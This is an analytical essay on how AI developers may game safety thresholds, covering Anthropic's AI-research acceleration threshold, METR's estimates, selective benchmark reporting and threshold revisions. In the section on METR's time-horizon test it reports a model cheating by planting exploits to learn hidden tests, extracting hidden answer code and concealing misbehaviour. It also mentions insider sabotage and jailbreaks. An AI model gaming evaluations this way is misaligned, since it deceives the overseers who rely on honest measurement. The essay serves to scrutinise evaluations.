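METR's best guess is that AI explains about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). At that share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to be double what Anthropic could expect without AI. If AI explained only half of the acceleration, progress could never reach double the pace expected without AI, however fast it became.

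Yet another passage in the policy requires only that it be "plausible" for automation to explain a substantial part of the doubling, and a 50 percent share would surely meet that standard. Two readers could accept the same figures and reach opposite conclusions, depending on which passage they treated as the test.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI progress holds steady only because AI tools offset a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

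### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and criticised the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A more basic problem was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the acceleration route to the threshold, in which AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating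 it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence, including earlier indicators of faster progress.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Zinner quotes the key phrase, that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor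 of 2".

Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. The cause matters because if people achieved the faster pace without much help from AI, and kept it up for three generations of models, that pace becomes the baseline to double. For example, if progress rose from 10 to 14 points a year through human work and then to 20 with AI, the final pace would be twice the original pace but only 1.43 times the new baseline.

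### The figure of 1.97

METR had access to a private version of the August report, and in November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

According to Zinner, METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

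"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a wider margin, since the phrase is also true of 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than the likely error in any estimate of this kind. Even a result of 2.03 would not have been decisive, because Anthropic would still have had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI and whether the trend would continue.

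### METR's separate estimate of 1.9

METR's other figure comes from a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and examined training data, computing budgets and results from unreleased models. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study also included about 15 interviews with key staff, and the full report runs to roughly 100 pages.

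The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. If we loosely treat that interval as a range of likely values, the true figure is nearly as likely to be above 2 as below it.

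METR derived the 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures in a report about the situation in July, and got the 1.9 by fitting benchmark scores that include models from later in the year. The 1.9 is therefore not an update of the 1.97, and the slightly lower figure in the later study is not a sign that progress slowed between July and October.

Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the main alternatives to AI as an explanation, did not cause the acceleration.

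According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR also says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The 1.9 would drop to about 1.7 if a fair baseline were 10 percent higher than the measured one, and rise to exactly 2 if it were 5 percent lower.

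Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement among METR's researchers about the estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the study that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by thezvi). She was judging the situation in the autumn, so her view does not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July.

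### Why Anthropic removed most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both November publications. In the larger study, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a fuller explanation from co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made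 METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

The safety argument is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor. Redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular one. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and that it redacted nothing. Their review was lightweight and based only on the internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer commercial secrets.

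METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. According to Scripps News, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Readers of the redacted study still have to rely on METR's judgment for much of what it concludes, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

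Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. A company that does this in the United States must file a prospectus describing its business and risks, and investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something important. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to disclose a possible crossing of the threshold, a reason it did not have when it wrote its risk reports.

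Zinner compared the successive versions and the system card, a technical and safety document, for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
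| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last version also dropped Anthropic's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR's two publications came out on 5 November, between the amendments. They may have influenced the determination, but the timing alone does not prove it.

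The system card and the final prospectus are compatible. The card is about one model, which in Anthropic's view does not seem close to replacing its researchers. The determination is about the pace of improvement from one model to the next. It uses the policy's provision for a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

The 2 November wording is harder to reconcile with the policy. Under the policy, a company that expects to double its pace soon may already have met the threshold. Anthropic could answer that "may" is weaker than "expect". In that case, it had become more confident in a forecast by 10 November, but it has not said why. The filing also omits the names of the future models, the size of the acceleration and when it should arrive.

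By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, its position under the policy and new security measures. The report does not appear to be out yet.

### What the crossing triggered

Crossing the threshold calls for logging, security research, Risk Reports with outside review, and systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies, which include examining its internal workings. Anthropic's own staff must also become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. The policy sets no deadline for this work, and crossing the threshold does not by itself stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of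 the crossing.

Some further duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must receive a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were justified. If Anthropic bases its determination on future models, it may have no current model with that label. It could then be over the threshold without yet owing this stricter review, although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could still ask for more scrutiny.

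Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead depends on the same label. The promise covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That evidence is probably hard to find, because the Indian Express quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

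### Gaming, slow measurement or a vague threshold

The evidence justifies suspicion that Anthropic gamed the threshold, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic described a figure that may have been 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2", and METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic also narrowed the definition a week before the cutoff date for models covered in the August report, and redactions prevent outsiders from checking its forecasts. However, even the higher figure was below 2, and people at METR were among the researchers who leaned in July toward thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed. Anthropic also gave METR the private figures that made its public wording look generous to the company.

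METR calculated both estimates, and it gained nothing if Anthropic stayed below the threshold. That makes bunching a less likely explanation for why both fell just below it.

Anthropic's determination that it had crossed the threshold is evidence against gaming, since it could have pointed to the 1.9 figure and waited. The evidence would be stronger if the crossing had been harder to admit, but the trigger didn't stop any work, and silence could have led to a shareholder lawsuit.

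Slow measurement could explain much of the record even if no one acted in bad faith. Suppose a developer's pace doubles overnight and an analyst measures progress over the previous 12 months. The analyst will find an acceleration of 1.25 times after three months, 1.5 times after six, and 2 times only after a full year. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" and that it had missed an acceleration before. Its published estimates also rose quickly. thezvi notes that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only six weeks before METR's 1.9. Part of that rise came from adding unreleased models rather than the passage of time.

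Delay is a weaker explanation for the August verdict than it first seems. The policy lets Anthropic count expected acceleration so that it doesn't have to wait for the benchmarks, and by 15 July the company had an unreleased model whose results it could use in a forecast.

The best-supported explanation is that the threshold is too vague to have a definite crossing date. Researchers at METR and Anthropic studied much of the same private data and were still unsure how to interpret it. The policy does not name an index, specify the baseline years or limit how far in the future an expected doubling can be. A company that expects a doubling in five years could arguably claim to have met the threshold today.

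Airbnb's Superhost rule also relies on old information, since it looks back over 12 months. But Airbnb fixes the period and the date of each assessment, so hosts know exactly when they gained or lost the status. Anthropic could have written an equally definite rule, for example that the threshold is crossed when one index grows at twice its average rate from 2023 to 2025. It would then have been clear when the threshold was crossed, though the index might have been as poor a guide to danger as xAI's limit on lying.

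A vague threshold also lets a developer choose a convenient date, so this explanation does not rule out gaming. Anthropic's record of its own forecasts is the evidence most likely to show whether the delay was honest. If it already expected a doubling before August, it may have met its threshold while telling the public that it had not. If its forecasts changed only in the autumn, the delay was probably honest. According to Zinner, METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

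## Choosing a favourable threshold, test or evaluator

Besides the date a threshold is crossed, a developer may be able to choose which test counts, how to score it, who runs it and which document contains the promise. Threshold-shopping means the developer picks among these options to get the verdict it prefers. This differs from manipulating a score because every number the developer reports can be true, and the bias comes from leaving out the other results.

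### How selection changes a verdict

Suppose a safety threshold is 50 points, a model's true score is 52, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model then has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 50 on a single test. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 50 is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40 percent.

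| Independent tests | Chance of a score below 50 if the developer reports the lowest | Chance if it reports the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

As a developer runs more tests, the lowest score becomes more misleading, even though the average becomes more reliable. A reader who sees only a score of 49 can't tell whether the developer also got 52 and 54.

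Selection matters most near the threshold and when tests disagree. For a model with a true score of 54, reporting the lowest of three tests raises the chance of a score below 50 only from 2 to 7 percent. For the model at 52, if the random error doubles to 4 points, reporting the lowest of three raises that chance from 31 to 67 percent. Repeated runs of one test usually share the same flaws, so a developer gains less from them than from switching to a different test or evaluator.

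To prove that a developer shopped for a favourable threshold, test or evaluator, an outsider has to show that the developer saw or could predict several results and picked one because of the verdict it gave. The best evidence is the unused results, which the developer usually has.

### Credit ratings

Banks that sell bonds and similar assets pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how safe the assets are. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that a bank that disagreed with the agency could "either tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". Only the second is shopping, since tweaking the numbers changes what the agency measures.

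Banks had been able to shop for ratings since the 1970s, yet ratings became badly inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the delay to complexity. In their model, an issuer sees several ratings, discloses only the most favourable and then auctions the asset. Each agency's rating is unbiased. When an asset is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. As assets become more complex, the ratings differ more and shopping becomes worthwhile.

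Suppose an asset is worth 100, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. With one agency, the average estimate is 100. With two, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, so the higher estimate averages 105. With three to choose from, the highest averages 107.5. If each estimate were off by only 1, the highest of three would average 100.75. Skreta and Veldkamp likewise conclude that more competition among agencies would worsen the bias.

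Skreta and Veldkamp also consider having investors, rather than issuers, commission the ratings. This would reduce the bias, but it could cause the market for information to collapse, because investors who can learn a rating without paying have little reason to buy one.

Regulators tried to make shopping for favourable credit ratings less rewarding or easier to see. In June 2008, the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for initial reviews of mortgage securities even if the bank then hired another agency, and to disclose which securities they had reviewed. Since 2013, European Union law has required issuers who want a rating for a structured product to hire at least two agencies, but an issuer can still approach four and hire the two that offer the highest ratings.

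Skreta and Veldkamp's theoretical result shows how shopping for ratings could have inflated them without any agency being biased, but not how much of the inflation it caused. Still, a test for dangerous capabilities resembles a complex asset more than a simple one, because competent testers can reach very different results. Adding outside evaluators could therefore give developers more verdicts to choose from, unless someone publishes all of them.

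### Starting again under a new account

A marketplace seller can shop for a favourable rating by abandoning accounts with bad records. Suppose a seller gets five stars from 90 percent of buyers and two stars from the rest, so the true average is 4.7. The platform awards a badge for an average of at least 4.8 after ten or more reviews. With exactly ten reviews, the seller needs five stars on every one, which happens 35 percent of the time. If the seller opens three accounts and collects ten reviews on each, the chance that at least one earns the badge is 72 percent. With 100 reviews on a single account, the chance is 12 percent.

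Minimum requirements make this slower and more expensive. For example, eBay's Top Rated badge has a 90-day minimum, so anyone who starts again in Britain or Ireland has to trade without it for about three months.

Sellers may also be able to choose lenient buyers. Hui, Jin and Liu found that larger sellers gained share in categories with critical buyers once eBay stopped counting most complaints. Those sellers may have avoided such categories before, or they may have found the new criteria easier to meet.

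An AI company can discard a model version that scored badly, and it may also be able to choose among scoring rules, test conditions, evaluators and frameworks.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR often summarises a model's ability as a *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

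METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

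| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

To see the reason for the spread, suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is below one half only if cheating counts as failure, which gives 40 percent. The rate is 67 percent if the tester discards the four tasks the model cheated on, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success.

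METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a loophole can take a skill that matters in cybersecurity. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. For a safety threshold, 11.3 hours is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of proven ability, not a ceiling.

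METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. But if a threshold had been set at 40 hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether the model crossed it. A developer that ran the test privately could have reported only the 11.3-hour estimate and truthfully said that it had followed METR's usual method.

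### Who chooses the evaluator

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR says it had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

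This is like a bank seeing a credit rating before deciding whether to use it. There is no evidence that OpenAI used its veto to get a better verdict, and the published account includes unwelcome findings, such as the model's tendency to conceal misbehaviour. But published evaluations can't show how often developers block other evaluations, because a blocked one would leave no public trace.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, limits this kind of selection. When outside review of a Risk Report is required, Anthropic can't restrict what the reviewer publishes about it, except to protect confidential information, so it can't suppress a verdict after reading it. But Anthropic chooses the reviewer, in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it can still look for a lenient one. The policy tries to prevent this by requiring experienced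 reviewers with incentives to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic, but it doesn't require the company to name candidates it rejected.

### The software around GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the test with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember.

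The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

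| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with those features also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9 percent in a table beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two different settings, but many readers saw only the two numbers. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without this caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent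 to Sol's 7.8, still a very large improvement. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia.

OpenAI had argued for the different settings before it released Astra. Its July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

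This is a good argument for reporting the higher score, since OpenAI trains its models with those features and uses them in its products, but not for comparing that score with a rival's or predecessor's result from a different harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's tools, and it now reports both.

OpenAI also selected among effort levels, and disclosed this in a note that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". TNW reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent, matching ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. Choosing the best effort level therefore added 1.3 points, compared with 36 from changing the harness at maximum effort.

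Fortune compared saved copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five other results after publication, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Without a record of all the runs, nobody outside OpenAI can tell routine corrections from the selection of favourable results.

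No safety commitment depends on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI benefits from a high score on it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold might instead choose the plainer harness. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the settings a company uses to advertise a model with those it uses in safety tests. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available scaffolding in capability tests, and OpenAI placed Astra above its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so this case is not evidence that it understated a danger.

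### Twenty-seven private variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

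Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, then submitted pairs of Cohere's own models:

| Models submitted | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 and 1,069 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 and 1,097 | 9 |

The identical copies show that luck can move a model several places on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance and isn't evidence of an unusual flaw in the leaderboard. The margins for the two different variants also overlap.

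LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects that the larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* come from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The objection is fair, because one passage of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives about 50 points for 20.

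The margins of error from the Cohere experiment give a more grounded estimate. If 27 identical variants each had a 95 percent margin of error of about 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the time instead of half, a modest advantage that could still change the order of closely ranked models.

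Further votes remove this luck, as LMArena points out, provided they are cast after the company chooses a variant. If the variants really differ, publishing the best one's score is not misleading, because the company has found the version that Arena's visitors prefer. The score becomes misleading if the public gets a different version. According to TNW, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged them.

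Testing many variants also gives a company more data, which can help it train for the leaderboard. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

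The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets every developer test variants. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, as the paper acknowledges, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased variants privately. When Arena has tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores, but it doesn't show how many variants a company tried.

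*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that selective disclosure happens, but not how much any particular company gained from it. Nobody outside Meta and Arena has seen the scores of all 27 variants. A developer could use the same method in a safety test by testing many versions and reporting the lowest score, although the result would describe what users get only if the developer released that version.

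### Anthropic's two frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks set different thresholds, which makes their commitments hard to compare. Anthropic also has more than one framework. On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan.

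Anthropic said the compliance framework would serve SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The documents also define catastrophe differently. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

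Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the compliance framework as an "alternative weaker" document with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the use of models inside the company. According to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the criticism, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by defending the separate framework on grounds of flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

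If Calvin is right about internal use, the omission matters, because much of the risk from automated AI research arises before a company releases anything. SB 53 covers part of this gap. As Anthropic describes the law, developers must confidentially give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This reporting requirement does not limit what a company may do.

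The compliance framework goes further than the voluntary policy on cyberattacks. It has tiers for evaluating models' capabilities in that area, whereas version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no threshold for them. The voluntary policy also makes few unconditional promises about what Anthropic will do at a threshold, so the company did not simply keep all its firm commitments out of the legal document.

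Writing two frameworks still lets a company choose the more favourable one for each promise. Breaking a promise in the compliance framework can lead to a fine, while breaking one that appears only in the voluntary policy mainly risks Anthropic's reputation. This gives a company a reason to put demanding promises in the voluntary policy. It also has a legitimate reason to do so, since companies would probably publish fewer ambitious goals if they could be fined for missing any of them.

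The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), adds that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so even a promise in the legal document may be hard to enforce. No public evidence shows that Anthropic moved a promise from one document to the other to escape a penalty. The best evidence of such a move would be earlier drafts of the compliance framework, particularly if they contained limits on internal use that Anthropic later removed.

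## Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

A developer that finds none of its published thresholds favourable can change one, because it wrote them. Marketplace sellers can't do this, so they had to adapt when eBay moved its cutoffs.

### The commitment problem

Economists call a promise *time-inconsistent* if the person making it will have good reason to break it when the moment comes to keep it. The argument that safety thresholds have this flaw runs as follows:

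1. A threshold changes what a developer does only if the developer would otherwise have gone ahead.
2. When the developer writes the threshold, no model is close to it, so the promise costs almost nothing. The bill arrives with the first model that reaches it.
3. By then the model may be worth a great deal, and rivals may be about to release something similar.
4. The developer can amend the threshold by a decision of its own board or executives.
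5. A developer that does whatever suits it at the time will therefore amend the threshold whenever obeying costs more than amending.

If all five premises hold, the promise is only as strong as the cost of breaking it, however strict the wording.

Suppose a threshold would delay a release by three months. The developer values the harm this prevents at $600 million and expects that amending the threshold would cost it $400 million in lost trust, staff departures and legal trouble. It will therefore keep the threshold as long as the delay costs less than $1 billion. If the model would earn $100 million a month, the delay costs $300 million and the developer accepts it, but at $2 billion a month the delay costs $6 billion and the developer rewrites the threshold, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

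An honest revision starts from a new estimate of the harm the rule prevents, rather than from the cost of obeying it. Research might show that the capability is far less dangerous than the developer feared, so that the delay prevents only $10 million of harm. Dropping the rule would then be justified even if obeying it cost fairly little. To an outsider, this looks the same as a revision made to avoid the cost of obeying, because in both cases the developer loosens the rule and gives an explanation.

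The second premise is the weakest, because a promise can influence a developer before it applies. Anthropic (2026) says its original policy prompted it to build the filters it switched on for Claude Opus 4. By the time the rule applied, complying had become practical. The commitment problem is therefore worst for thresholds that require safeguards a developer finds impractical or does not yet know how to build.

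### Early thresholds were guesses

Defenders of revision reply that nobody in 2023 knew where the dangerous levels were. A developer that never changed its first guesses would waste effort on harmless capabilities and miss real dangers. Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for most of them. The table lists some of the smaller revisions.

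| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and adapt without help | More testing and faster preparation at that point | The capability, at the level first chosen, did not need the stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
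| October 2024 | Spend 1 percent of computing on elicitation; leave a sixfold safety buffer below a threshold | Match the effort of likely attackers; estimate the buffer informally | Fixed methods go out of date, and the science could not support a precise buffer |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever the safeguards move up a level | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
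| July 2026 | Show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | The company had grown, and some of the material was very sensitive |

The reply is strong for the first row. Anthropic had picked self-copying as a stopgap while it worked out what to worry about, and later concluded that the stopgap was too low. In the same October 2024 edition, it also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for AI research.

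The next two rows are harder to judge because Anthropic had already failed to meet the old rules. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that its latest tests had finished three days late. Some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It then doubled the interval between tests and dropped the numerical buffer. The delay was trivial and Anthropic volunteered it, but a company can always stay in compliance by rewriting each rule it misses.

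If early thresholds were honest guesses, some should have turned out too lax. If errors in each direction were equally likely and independent, five corrections in a row would all loosen the rules only about 3 percent of the time. Real errors may not be balanced, since developers who knew little may have erred on the side of caution. Even so, a developer whose corrections nearly always loosen its rules owes a better explanation than one whose corrections go both ways.

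### The security standard for Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard it was about to apply for the first time. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections include measures against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the measures had to stop. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders working for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

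Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and gave two reasons. First, the danger at this level comes from many people having an unguarded model that helps with weapons. That is more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft, and the few employees able to steal a model would add little to the danger. Second, for automated research, the other capability tied to the standard, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which can happen without anyone stealing it.

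The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker, because someone who stole a model that can do research could use it to speed up a less careful project. The exclusion could also matter a good deal if many technical staff count as sophisticated insiders, and outsiders don't know how many do.

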